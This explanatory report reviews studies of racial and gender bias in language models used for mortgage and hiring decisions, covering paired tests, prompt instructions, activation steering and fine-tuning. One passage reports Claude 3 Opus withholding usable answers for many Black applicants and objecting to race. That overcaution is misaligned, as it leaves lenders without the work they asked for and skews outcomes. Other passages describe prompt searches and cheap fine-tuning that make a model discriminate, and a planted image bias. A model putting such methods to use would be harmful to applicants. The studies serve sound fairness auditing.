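Six of the eight models had an adverse impact ratio (AIR) above 0.90, yet all eight recommended significantly higher interest rates for Black applicants. Meta's two Llama models approved almost everyone, so a gap could appear only in the interest rates they recommended. Upstart's more lenient banks had a similar pattern.

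The table also doesn't show a problem with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model. It gave a usable answer for nearly all the white applicants but only 74% of the Black ones, even after up to ten attempts. When the researchers allowed longer replies, it often objected to the inclusion of race. This behaviour was presumably meant to prevent discrimination, but if a lender treated every unanswered application as a refusal, approval rates would be about 84% for white applicants and 55% for Black applicants, for an AIR of 0.66.

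Real applicants can also drop out before a decision. *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025) covers more than 37 million applications and counts incomplete and withdrawn ones separately from denials. A lender that calculates its AIR only from completed decisions would miss any gap in dropout rates.

GPT-4 Turbo treated some other protected groups worse too, though by less. It approved applicants aged 70 about 1.6 percentage points less often than those aged 30, and recommended interest rates 0.17 percentage points higher. Hispanic applicants did worse than applicants whose race the prompt didn't state. The researchers found no significant difference between men and women.

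### What the experiment shows about the base model

The prompt did not tell the models to treat applicants differently by race, and the researchers had not trained them for lending, so the models must have learned to respond to race before the researchers used them. Approval gaps also ranged from zero to 32 points across models given the same prompt and applications, which supports this conclusion.

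These results trace the gap to the supplier's model but don't show which stage of training produced it. The models might have learned it from the original training text or from later training in how to answer. The prompt also contributed by mentioning race and asking for an immediate answer with no reasoning.

A lender using such a test would have to repeat it. When the researchers sent GPT-4 Turbo the same applications three months later, the approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 points and the rate gap from 0.35 to 0.44. The change looks too large to be due to chance, but the researchers did not establish whether OpenAI had altered the model. If the approval rate for white applicants had stayed at 96%, the AIR would have fallen to about 0.86, below the stricter threshold.

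### What happens when the lender withholds race

A lender would not normally tell a model the applicant's race. But Bowen and colleagues argue that an explicit label should be easy for a model to ignore, so its failure to do so raises concern about subtler signals such as names and addresses. They tested both of these signals on GPT-4 Turbo.

With names that most people perceive as Black or white, the approval gap was 1.3 percentage points and the rate gap was 0.10. When the researchers instead compared the cities with the largest and smallest Black population shares in each state, the approval gap was not statistically significant and the rate gap was 0.06. These results support the objection, since they suggest that a lender that withheld race would probably see much smaller gaps than the main experiment found.

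But smaller gaps are also harder to detect. The name experiment had 3,000 applications in each group. If these had come from unrelated people, a gap of 1.3 points would give a z-score of about 1.8, below the usual significance threshold of 2. Comparing each application with its twin raises the z-score to about 2.6, because differences in income and debt cancel out. A lender looking only at its ordinary approvals has no twins to compare, so it could easily dismiss the same gap as noise.

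Names and cities also carry information besides race, as the researchers acknowledge. A name may suggest social class, and a city may suggest local housing risks. The smaller gaps are therefore weaker evidence of a response to race itself.

The test applications were also simpler than those a working system might process. Each contained a short list of facts, and each of the three credit scores was equally common in both groups. A lender's tool might read emails, bank statements and staff notes, any of which could hint at race. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, warn that hand-made test cases often fail to reflect real use. They studied hate speech detection and biographies, but a lender testing a few simple fields would face the same problem.

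### Paired tests and real outcomes

Unlike a paired test, a comparison of real outcomes also reflects differences in applicants' finances. Bowen and colleagues showed how much this matters with another 1,000 loans, which they matched to records from the mortgage company Freddie Mac to get real credit scores.

| Extra interest for Black borrowers (percentage points) | Before adjusting for credit risk | After adjusting |
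|---|---|---|
| Real lenders | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race withheld | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race disclosed | 0.68 | 0.43 |

The first two gaps are no longer statistically significant after adjustment for credit score, debt relative to income, and loan size relative to the property's value. With race withheld, the unadjusted gap is 0.30, close to the 0.35 in the main experiment. However, most of the 0.30 gap comes from credit risk, while the 0.35 gap comes entirely from the race label. Someone who saw only the two averages could not tell these causes apart.

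Real approvals pose the same difficulty. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) found that observable risk factors explain most of the racial gap in mortgage denials. A gap of about one to two percentage points remains after accounting for those factors, and risk factors missing from the data explain at least part of it. GPT-4 Turbo's response to names was about as large as this remaining gap, so a lender would struggle to isolate that effect in its own approvals.

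But a paired test can miss disparities caused by other details in the application. Suppose a model penalises small down payments more than the risk justifies, and Black applicants make smaller ones on average. Changing the name on an application doesn't change the down payment, so the test finds no gap even though the lender's AIR falls. Paired tests therefore cannot replace the outcome comparisons used to find disparate impact.

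Bowen and colleagues also argue that the higher rates made no business sense because Black borrowers were not significantly more likely to fall behind on payments, but this evidence is weak. They estimated a difference of 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of 4.2, so the true difference could be several points in either direction. The sample also included only loans that lenders had approved.

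### Later tests with different results

Later studies have found biases of different sizes and even in different directions. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, gave five open models 197 simulated mortgage applications in two versions that differed by race. When the prompt contained only a credit score and race, one model, Command R, offered Black applicants rates 0.97 points lower on average. When the prompt also included income, debts and other details, Command R offered them rates 0.23 points higher. A test with one prompt may therefore reveal little about how the same model behaves with another.

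In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) changed the neighbourhood instead of the applicant's race. They took 8,373 real applications from areas with large minority populations and paired each with a version set in a mostly white area of similar income. Averaged across states and groups, Llama 3.1 8B denied the minority-area applications 12 percentage points more often. The gap was 8.8 points for the same model adapted for finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.6 for Mistral 7B.

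These gaps may be larger than most lenders would see. Real lenders had denied all of the original applications, and Bowen and colleagues had already found that bias was worse for risky applicants. The prompt also contained no credit score but stated the area's minority population share, which a lender could leave out.

Mistral's decisions were nearly equal, but the reasons it gave for denials differed. Among applications it denied in both versions, it gave the vague reason "Other" for 51% of the versions from Hispanic areas of New York, compared with 8% of the white-area versions. An AIR would not show this difference, but such a vague reason may not meet ECOA's requirements.

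Other studies found no gap or one in the opposite direction. Tripathy and Buckmann found almost equal approval rates, 27.27% for white names and 27.13% for Black ones. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, looking for factors that changed decisions without appearing in the model's stated reasoning. The racial and ethnic gaps they reported all favoured minority applicants, by about four to six percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4 and about two in QwQ-32B. They reported none for the other five models, but those models may still have had gaps, because the method discarded factors that a model openly discussed.

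The study also found that three models favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by two to five points. That could disadvantage people from some national backgrounds, and a tester who changed only names would not discover it.

Newer models might be less biased against Black people. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of job applications each. The only model from 2023 favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to three points, and four showed no significant difference. The researchers suggest that developers' later training changed the models' behaviour, though they had only one older model for comparison.

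But Llama 3.1 8B, which favoured Black names the most in hiring, also had the largest gap against minority neighbourhoods in the mortgage test by Agarwal and colleagues. It also offered Black applicants higher interest rates in both of Cook and Kazinnik's tests. The studies used different signals and prompts, so they don't show which difference caused the reversal. Still, a lender could not safely rely on a supplier's fairness test from another task, even for the same model.

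### What an instruction to avoid bias can do

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt. Bowen and colleagues added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The added sentence eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and reduced the gap in recommended interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. Recommended rates fell for both groups, but by more for Black applicants.

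A second instruction, to comply with fair lending law, worked less well. It cut the approval gap by about 70% and the rate gap by 30%, partly by treating white applicants worse. Approvals fell by about four percentage points for white applicants and rose by about two for Black applicants. Recommended rates rose for both groups, by 0.18 points for white applicants and about 0.08 for Black applicants. A lender that checked only the gaps would count this as an improvement and miss the higher rates.

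The researchers tested these instructions only on prompts that stated the applicant's race. A stated race may be easier for a model to disregard than the associations of a name, so the result might not apply to a lender that withholds race from the model.

Agarwal and colleagues tried three other instructions, with mixed results. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore neighbourhood characteristics cut its denial gap from 12 points to 5.6, but the same instruction slightly increased Qwen's gap. Telling Llama to act as a fair lending examiner increased its gap to 14.1. Telling Qwen to be fair and follow ECOA increased its gap from 4.1 to 6.8. The researchers did not use the chat format these models were trained on, which may have weakened the effect of the instructions.

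Some of the bias also moved into the reasons the models gave for denial. They cited "Other" significantly more often for minority-area applications in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group without an instruction, and in 35 with the ECOA instruction. Llama also began to cite credit history more often for minority areas, although the prompt contained no credit history.

Cook and Kazinnik argue that instructions may mask bias without removing it. Their evidence is how strongly the models represent race internally, which is suggestive but doesn't directly test the effect of an instruction. As an alternative to instructions, they adjusted the model's internal representation to counteract its response to race. This reduced rate gaps by about a third on average and by around 70% at best, but it requires access to the model's weights.

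An instruction doesn't change the base model's weights, so the original gap can return if someone removes or rewords the instruction. That may be acceptable for a lender, because equal decisions help applicants even if the underlying association remains.

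## A mortgage experiment with equal outcomes and racial information inside the model

Tripathy and Buckmann found that a racial association can also remain inside a model that already approves Black and white applicants equally. They conclude that audits should examine a model's internal workings as well as its outputs. Both work at the Bank of England, but their 2026 paper is a preliminary draft and gives only their own views.

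### Nearly identical approval rates

The researchers created 1,500 pairs of applications with varying credit scores, incomes, loan amounts, loan-to-value ratios and counties. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, which came from a list of 15 names typical of Black Americans or a list of 15 typical of white Americans. Gemma-3-12B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download, had to answer A for approve or B for deny.

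The approval rates of 27.27% for white names and 27.13% for Black names give an AIR of about 0.995. The model decided differently for the two names in 22 of the 1,500 pairs, approving only the application with the white name in 12 and only the one with the Black name in 10. If names made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 83% of the time (p = 0.83).

The result is also fairly precise. In a paired test, the uncertainty depends on the number of split pairs:

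standard error ≈ √22 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 0.31 percentage points

For applications like these, the true gap therefore probably lies between half a point in favour of Black names and three-quarters of a point in favour of white names.

A model could have a slight bias against one group that doesn't change any of its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann checked for this by comparing the model's confidence, meaning its score for "approve" minus its score for "deny", and found no significant difference by race. This check is useful because the model denied nearly three-quarters of the applications, and many were probably too weak for a name to change the decision. However, the test used only 30 names, so other names might give different results.

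### Measuring the difference inside the model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, of which Gemma-3-12B has 48. After each layer, it has a long list of numbers for each piece of the text, which the next layer adjusts. The researchers compared these lists at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, where information from the whole application comes together. For each layer l, they calculated the average difference between paired applications:

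μₗ = (1/N) × Σ(hₗ,Black − hₗ,white)

where N is the number of pairs and h is the list of numbers for one application.

Suppose each list had only two numbers. In one pair, the white-named application gives (100, 60) and the Black-named one gives (101, 60). In another pair, the lists are (80, 70) and (81, 72), in the same order. The differences are (1, 0) and (1, 2), so their average, μ, is (1, 1).

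In Gemma, the size of μ grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann describe this as the model amplifying a racial signal and then suppressing it. But the lists also grow from layer to layer. At both layers 24 and 46, μ was about 1% of the size of a typical list, so the signal's growth between those layers mostly matched that of the lists.

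Some difference is inevitable because the names are different words. As a control, the researchers repeated the measurement with pairs of names from the same racial group. The average difference was much smaller, even relative to the size of the lists. The model therefore responds to something that the names in each group have in common. That could be race or something people associate with the names, such as social class.

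### Adding the difference back

To test whether this information could affect decisions, the researchers used activation steering, which changes a model's internal numbers while it is running. They replaced the list at one layer with

h + d × α × μₗ

and let the remaining layers continue as usual. Here d is +1 to push an application towards the Black average or −1 to push it towards the white average, and α is the strength of the push. They tested strengths from 5 to 40.

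The steering tests used 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 white-named applications and 31 Black-named ones. Steering the 32 approved white-named applications towards the Black average at a strength of 40 turned almost all of them into denials when done in layers 18 to 24, but had little effect in earlier or later layers.

The researchers tested whether the larger differences in later layers still carried usable information by taking μ from layers 40 to 46 and adding it at layer 24. With μ from layer 46, a strength of 10 was enough to reverse all 32 approvals. This suggests that the later differences are not just noise, though part of their greater effect may come simply from their being larger than the difference at layer 24.

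Steering Black-named applications towards the white average changed far fewer decisions than steering in the opposite direction, and steering rarely turned a denial into an approval for either group. The rarity of new approvals may have little to do with race, since a denied applicant might have a credit score too low for any change linked to a name to overcome. The weaker effect on Black-named applications is more informative, because the steering was equally strong and differed only in direction.

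Differences between names of the same race were also much less effective at reversing approvals. This is some evidence that the effect is related to race, but those differences were smaller, so multiplying them by the same factor gave a weaker push. A stricter control would make every push the same size.

Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also approved both groups at similar rates, while the internal difference grew across their layers. In Qwen, steering worked best in later layers and mainly changed decisions on Black-named applications, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on the model.

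Steering did not reliably change Llama's decisions. At the layers where steering had an effect, the model gave the two allowed answers a combined probability of less than 50%, which suggests that steering had disrupted the model. Tripathy and Buckmann do not treat these results as evidence that Llama is more robust.

### A push much stronger than a change of name

μ is the average change in the model's internal numbers when a name is changed from white to Black, so steering at a strength of 1 adds a change of that size. In the two-number example, steering the first white-named application at a strength of 1 gives (101, 61), which is close to its real Black-named twin, while a strength of 40 gives (140, 100), which resembles neither twin. In Gemma at layer 24, a strength of 40 adds a change about 40% as large as the original list of internal numbers.

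The weakest push in the experiment was five times the average effect of changing a name. Changing a name in the paired test was in effect a push of strength 1, and it barely changed the decisions.

Such strong pushes can give misleading results. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common methods, including ones based on average differences, move a model's internal numbers outside their normal range. Sometimes this is harmless because the change doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate pathways that the model doesn't use on ordinary text, so that an experiment produces the expected result for the wrong reason.

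*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked for this problem when it used steering on Gemma 3 to study how models report their confidence. It kept the changes within natural variation. The altered lists were between 0.91 and 1.10 times their original length and pointed in almost the same direction as before. A change 40% as large as the original list cannot meet both conditions, whichever way it points.

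But moving a model's internal numbers outside their normal range doesn't prove that an experiment used the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models and tested whether various measures could detect when an intervention had used one. Distance from the model's normal internal numbers was an unreliable measure, and interventions that used a planted pathway were often closer to normal than those that didn't.

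Liu and Chen found signs of the problem in at most 0.8% of successful interventions in the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share reached about 30% on a grammar task, but only with a method that deliberately avoided the parts of the model where the relevant information normally lies. These results are somewhat reassuring about steering in general, but Liu and Chen used strengths of only up to 5 when steering by average differences, so the results are weak evidence about a strength of 40.

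Researchers can also test a model's use of race with more natural changes. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave Gemma 2B fictional university applications and found that it admitted 26% more white than Black applicants. They then looked for the part of its internal numbers that encodes race and replaced the values there with those from another applicant. In two small models, this led to the same decision as changing the applicant's name in 74% to 85% of cases. Because the replacement values came from other applications, this is better evidence that a model uses racial information in ordinary operation. But an outcome test could already find the racial gap in Gemma 2B's admissions.

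### Containing information about race and using it

A model that reads names almost inevitably contains information that distinguishes them, which can have legitimate uses such as addressing a letter to the right person. American fair lending law concerns how a lender treats people and how its practices affect them, so an internal difference that changes no decisions does not by itself show either kind of discrimination.

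Cook and Kazinnik's mortgage test illustrates the difference between containing racial information and using it. In one version, they replaced the applicant's race with a college, either the historically Black Howard University or the mostly white Brigham Young University. The internal signal for race rose sharply at the college's name. But when the prompt also included the applicant's finances, the average interest rate gap between the two colleges was only 0.01 to 0.16 percentage points across five models.

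The size of a difference inside a model may also be a poor guide to the size of a gap in outcomes. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, asked six language models to recommend books, films and games to users whose prompts differed only in gender, age or race. They measured how much each change affected the model's internal numbers and its recommendations. The average correlation between the two effects ranged from 0.04 to 0.22, on a scale from −1 to 1.

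In the three cases that Lu and colleagues measured directly, all involving gender, steering shrank the internal difference but made the recommendations less equal. In one case, the internal difference fell by a factor of almost eight, while the output difference rose from 0.36 to 0.76 on a scale where 0 means identical lists. A lender that relied on the internal measure would have thought the model had improved. Recommendation lists can vary in many more ways than a loan decision, so the results may not carry over directly to lending.

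The racial information inside the model is also hard to interpret. Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders to look for interpretable features at four layers of Gemma, but the features that differed by race after accounting for finances and location had no recognisable connection to race. The information may be spread across many features, or the autoencoders may have been too small to isolate it.

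*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* reports that the same technique worked on Google's earlier Gemma 2 models, where it found a feature that responds to phrases such as "African American". An explicit phrase may be easier to isolate than the associations of a name. An auditor who finds no racial feature therefore can't conclude that the model contains no racial information.

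### Gaps created by new prompts and small changes in training

Tripathy and Buckmann's tests with altered prompts are closer to how lenders use models, because a lender can change a prompt without access to the weights. They had another language model search for instructions that would reduce approvals for Black-named applicants while keeping approvals for white-named applicants roughly steady. They ran the search four times and tested the best prompt from each run on 500 new pairs.

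| Search run | White-named applicants approved | Black-named applicants approved | AIR | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6% | 10.0% | 0.27 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 24.4% | 2.8% | 0.11 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.8% | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 19.6% | 17.8% | 0.91 | 0.7 |

The AIR and z figures follow from the approval rates, using the usual formula for two separate groups. An outcome test repeated after the change would easily catch the first three gaps at either the 0.80 or the 0.90 threshold. The fourth gap would pass at both thresholds. It is nine applicants out of 500 and could be due to chance, although a paired analysis might show more clearly whether it is.

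None of the prompts told the model to discriminate by race, but the two that produced the largest gaps told it to consider applicants' names. A fair lending reviewer should notice that instruction before running any test. The other two prompts were subtler and produced smaller gaps. They also seem to have reduced approvals for everyone, since the model had approved about 27% of each group under the original prompt in the main test. A lender would probably notice a fall of that size.

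The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma on 500 pairs of applications, rewarding it for denying Black-named applicants. The fine-tuning changed only 5,888 of the model's roughly 12 billion parameters and cost less than a dollar, but it produced a large approval gap. The gap also appeared with names that were not in the training data, so the model must have relied on something the names had in common.

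This shows how easily someone can make a model discriminate, but not that the model was biased beforehand. The researchers trained it to discriminate, and the same method might also teach it to reject applicants from an arbitrary set of counties. Both experiments tested deliberate attempts, so they don't show how often a gap appears when a lender adapts a model for an ordinary purpose.

### Why a passed test doesn't last

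*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that ordinary changes to a prompt can also create gaps. In its experiments, models chose job candidates to interview, using CVs that differed in signals of race or gender. In a simple setting, with an instruction to avoid bias, four open models, including Gemma-3-12B, had racial gaps of less than two percentage points.

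The researchers then added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, and kept the instruction. Gaps appeared in all four models, and one model's gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Across all the models and settings, including commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The effect persisted when the researchers removed statements about diversity from one company's description.

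These results support Tripathy and Buckmann's warning that equal outcomes in one setting may not hold in another. But they make it less clear that the models are suppressing a bias against Black people, because the gaps here favored them. They also show that a more realistic outcome test can reveal the problem without an examination of the model's internal numbers.

In a similar example from lending, Llama-3.1-8B approved both groups about equally in Tripathy and Buckmann's test, which signaled race through names, but Agarwal and colleagues found that it denied applications from minority areas 12 points more often. The prompts and applications also differed, so the use of areas instead of names may not be the only reason the results differed. Still, a lender that tested only names would have missed a gap that another outcome test could find.

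A lender should therefore treat a test result as applying to a particular combination of model, prompt, settings and inputs. A change to any of these, including a supplier's update to the base model, could require a new test, as GPT-4 Turbo's larger gap after three months suggests. The lender could keep a fixed set of paired applications and run them through the changed system before it goes live. It would still need to compare real outcomes afterwards.

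The paired applications should resemble the lender's real ones, include enough borderline cases for a small bias to change some decisions, and cover several signals of group membership. If the model outputs reasons for denials, the lender can compare those without access to the weights. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, Llama's stated reasons included collateral in 39.7% of denials for Hispanic areas of New York and 25.4% for the matching white areas. The two versions of each application had identical loan-to-value ratios, the only direct measure of collateral in the prompt.

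A lender can't test every wording if loan officers write their own prompts, and a small gap like the one in Tripathy and Buckmann's fourth run could pass every retest. To know when to retest, the lender also has to know that something has changed, and it depends partly on its supplier for that.

### What an internal test could add

Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require suppliers to show that steering a model with demographic differences doesn't systematically change its decisions. Taken literally, this standard would be hard to apply. Strong enough steering can change almost any model's decisions, and a model might appear to pass because steering has made its answers incoherent, as happened with Llama. The rule would need a maximum steering strength, a check that the model still works normally, and control tests with equally strong steering in unrelated directions.

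Internal methods are more useful in practice when an outcome test has already found a gap. Karvonen and Marks identified the directions in a model's internal numbers that correspond to race and gender, then moved the model's representation of each applicant to the midpoint between the groups along those directions. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting they tested. It also worked when the only sign of race was the applicant's college, even though the directions came from a separate set of simple examples.

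This adjustment removes a difference between applicants, whereas the push at a strength of 40 exaggerates it. But the adjustment also lowered Gemma-3-12B's score on a general knowledge test from 73.2% to 69.5%.

Internal corrections also need retesting. When Nguyen and Tan averaged the racial information across applicants, they reduced Gemma 2B's bias by 37% to 57%. But the correction could fail when they changed the prompt's format or stated the applicant's race directly. A lender that corrected one version of its tool could therefore lose the benefit by rewriting the prompt.

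Access to the model's internal numbers is a further obstacle. A lender that runs an open model on its own computers can examine and adjust them, and Cook and Kazinnik expect banks to prefer such models because customer data stays in-house. A lender that pays to use a closed model would have to rely on the supplier, which may not know the lender's prompt or what its applications look like.

Tripathy and Buckmann are right that equal approvals don't guarantee fairness after a model is adapted. Their experiments give less support to the broader claim that an outcome test is insufficient for the system a lender actually uses. No one seems to have published a direct reply to the paper. The best argument for routine internal tests would be evidence that they predict which models will develop approval gaps after ordinary changes. As a partial test, Tripathy and Buckmann propose checking whether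 models with stronger internal bias are also easier to manipulate through prompts or fine-tuning.

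## Experiments on whether a base model's bias survives fine-tuning

A lender that fine-tunes a base model on its own past decisions may find a gap in approvals without knowing what caused it. If the base model did, changing supplier might help. If the lender's past decisions did, a new base model would learn the same gap from those records, so the lender would have to correct them.

Since about 2020, researchers have tested how much of a model's bias remains after further training. Most of their experiments used short texts or photographs, and none tested a working credit system. The results conflict, partly because the researchers adapted the models in different ways.

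### Early experiments with text

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. Developers reused embeddings in many applications, much as they now reuse base models. Researchers commonly measured an embedding's bias by checking, for example, whether male words were closer to career words and female words closer to family words. They assumed that an embedding with a worse score would lead to more biased applications.

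To test this, the team made embeddings more or less biased and built applications on each version. One application identified whom a pronoun referred to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish. Across hundreds of trained models, the embedding's bias score did not reliably predict the application's bias. In the pronoun task, the two were moderately correlated with word2vec embeddings but not with fastText embeddings.

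Changing the embedding could still reverse a gap in precision between groups, even though the usual score was a poor guide to such gaps. In English, the detector built on unmodified fastText was 10 percentage points more precise for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, while the one built on word2vec was four points less precise for hate speech aimed at men.

The problem arose partly because the two measurements often covered different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with matching word lists and found moderate to high correlations in the pronoun task, but little or none for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation in another experiment disappeared when the internal measurement used a different dataset from the application.

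Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, ran a more direct test by changing the base model before fine-tuning it. They used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. They changed its word embeddings to weaken the association between occupations and pronouns. The correction worked on the base model but barely affected the finished classifier, which was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

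The researchers also replaced RoBERTa's weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned in pretraining. After fine-tuning, its gaps across the 28 occupations had a 0.93 correlation with the normal model's, so fine-tuning on the biographies alone was enough to produce almost the same bias.

In a second task, flagging toxic comments on Wikipedia, the base model alone could also produce the bias. RoBERTa often wrongly flagged harmless comments containing words such as "gay". When the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned such words from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model's pattern of errors hardly changed (its correlation with the original pattern was 0.93). In the model without pretraining, the correlation was 0.09. Either source could produce the bias, so removing only one had little effect.

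Rebalancing the biographies so that each occupation had equal numbers of men and women also failed. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, found the same with BERT, a similar model. (They work in model risk management at Wells Fargo but were giving their own views.) They did reduce the gap for every occupation by deleting 75 words closely associated with "he" or "she". Rebalancing had left those words in place, so the model could still infer gender. A lender could similarly delete revealing words from its fine-tuning data, but some of them might also help predict repayment.

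### Planting a bias and overwriting it

For *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) planted a bias in image models and checked whether it survived. They explain why it might with a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight. For each training example, the model adjusts each weight by

change in weight = −step size × (prediction − correct answer) × input

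If an input is zero in every fine-tuning example, fine-tuning never changes its weight. Suppose a base model gives documents in Spanish lower scores, and a lender fine-tunes it only on documents in English. The input for "Spanish" is always zero, so the penalty remains, and a test on the lender's English-speaking applicants cannot detect it. A large model mixes its inputs together, so in practice fine-tuning on English documents may also change how it scores Spanish ones.

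The researchers added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs used in pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model for other tasks using photographs without squares. Adding a square to a test photograph still caused more errors in this model than in one without the planted bias. The effect was weaker when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model than when they fine-tuned only its last layer.

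The researchers also added squares evenly across all categories in the fine-tuning data, so that a square no longer predicted anything. This removed the bias when they retrained the whole model but not when they retrained only the last layer. A more natural bias, a model's learned association between men and old age, also remained after they retrained only the last layer on a balanced set of faces.

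Wang and Russakovsky (*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, 2023) were more optimistic about correcting a bias through new data. They pretrained an image model to recognise gender, then fine-tuned it on 1,024 photographs to detect features such as earrings. It produced a larger gender gap than less biased base models did for four of the 11 features. The gap was more likely to carry over if the feature was hard to see or strongly correlated with gender in the new data. Fine-tuning on more photographs reduced the effect of the base model, which stopped mattering at about 512 photographs for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

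The researchers then changed the mix of people in the fine-tuning data. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and the model wrongly reported bags far more often for men. Accuracy in the table is the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Women's share of fine-tuning photographs showing bags | Gap in false reports between men and women | Accuracy (AUC) |
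|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46 points | 0.88 |
| 30% | 27 points | 0.88 |
| 40% | 5 points | 0.85 |

The test shows that a developer can sometimes reduce a gap without knowing its source. It doesn't show that the base model caused the original gap, because some of that gap probably came from the fine-tuning data.

Wang and Russakovsky retrained every layer, and they suggest this is why their results differ from those of Salman and colleagues. The yellow-square experiment supports this explanation, because new data also removed the bias there when the whole model could change. A lender may not be able to retrain every layer of a closed model, because the supplier decides how customers can fine-tune it. The lender may also lack the right data, since it has no repayment records for the applicants it refused.

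### Removing stereotypes before financial decisions

The closest experiment to lending is *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026). The team corrected three open language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini) for gender stereotypes about money, then tested whether their later predictions became fairer. A typical training question asked who often has difficulty paying back a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Training minimised a total made up of four parts:

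−λ₁ × error on the stereotyped answer + λ₂ × error on the opposite answer + λ₃ × (difference between the answers' probabilities)² + λ₄ × change on neutral questions

The λs set how much each part matters. The minus sign makes the stereotyped answer less likely, and the second part makes the opposite answer more likely. The third part stops the model from adopting the opposite stereotype, and the fourth preserves its other abilities. An older method without the third part pushed Gemma's average probability for the stereotyped answer from 81% to zero. The new method brought it to 45% and brought the other two models within three points of an even split.

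The researchers then used each model to predict employment, high income or creditworthiness from a written version of a person's record. In one set-up, they kept the language model fixed and trained a conventional model on its internal numbers. In the other, they fine-tuned the language model itself. They measured the gaps in the models' positive predictions, accuracy and error rates between men and women.

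The correction narrowed the gap in 47 of 54 comparisons, but most improvements were small. On the income data, the gap in positive predictions fell by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. For the fine-tuned models, the narrowing was statistically significant for gaps in positive predictions and error rates (p = 0.019 for each) but not for gaps in accuracy (p = 0.089). The significance test was based on how often a gap narrowed, not by how much.

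Six of the seven exceptions came from the German Credit data, the only lending dataset. After fine-tuning, the gap in positive predictions rose from 5.0 to 11.8 points for Llama but fell from 13.8 to 7.0 for Phi. The dataset covers only 1,000 people, so chance could explain much of both changes. The fine-tuned models were also less accurate on it than ordinary logistic regression. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that correcting a base model would make real loan decisions fairer.

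Its most interesting result comes from combining two corrections. Besides correcting the base model, the researchers made a copy of each training record with the person's sex reversed, so that sex would be less useful for the prediction. The table shows the gap in positive predictions on the employment data, with the language model kept fixed.

| | Llama | Gemma | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.4 points | 7.1 points | 7.5 points |
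| Base model corrected | 7.1 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Task data corrected | 8.0 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| Both corrected | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Each correction alone had a modest effect, but together they removed most of the gap. This resembles the toxicity experiment, where eliminating the bias required removing both pretraining and the comments that mentioned identity terms. The pattern did not hold on the income data, where the same combination barely narrowed the gap.

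### Why the results differ

The type of correction may explain part of the disagreement. Steed and colleagues adjusted only RoBERTa's word embeddings, while Arzaghi and colleagues retrained the whole model. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) also reduced bias through extra training and found that the benefit carried over to later tasks. But the type of correction can't explain why RoBERTa developed almost the same occupational gaps without any pretraining. In that case, the biographies must have been enough to recreate the bias.

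How developers adapt the model also matters. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) point out that most early work fine-tuned models that fill in missing words, such as RoBERTa. The Apple researchers instead prompted four models that generate text, as most current base models do. They measured gender bias by how much more often a model linked an occupation with "he" than with "she". The correlation between a model's bias before and after prompting was at least 0.94 for gender, but as low as 0.42 for nationality in a different task.

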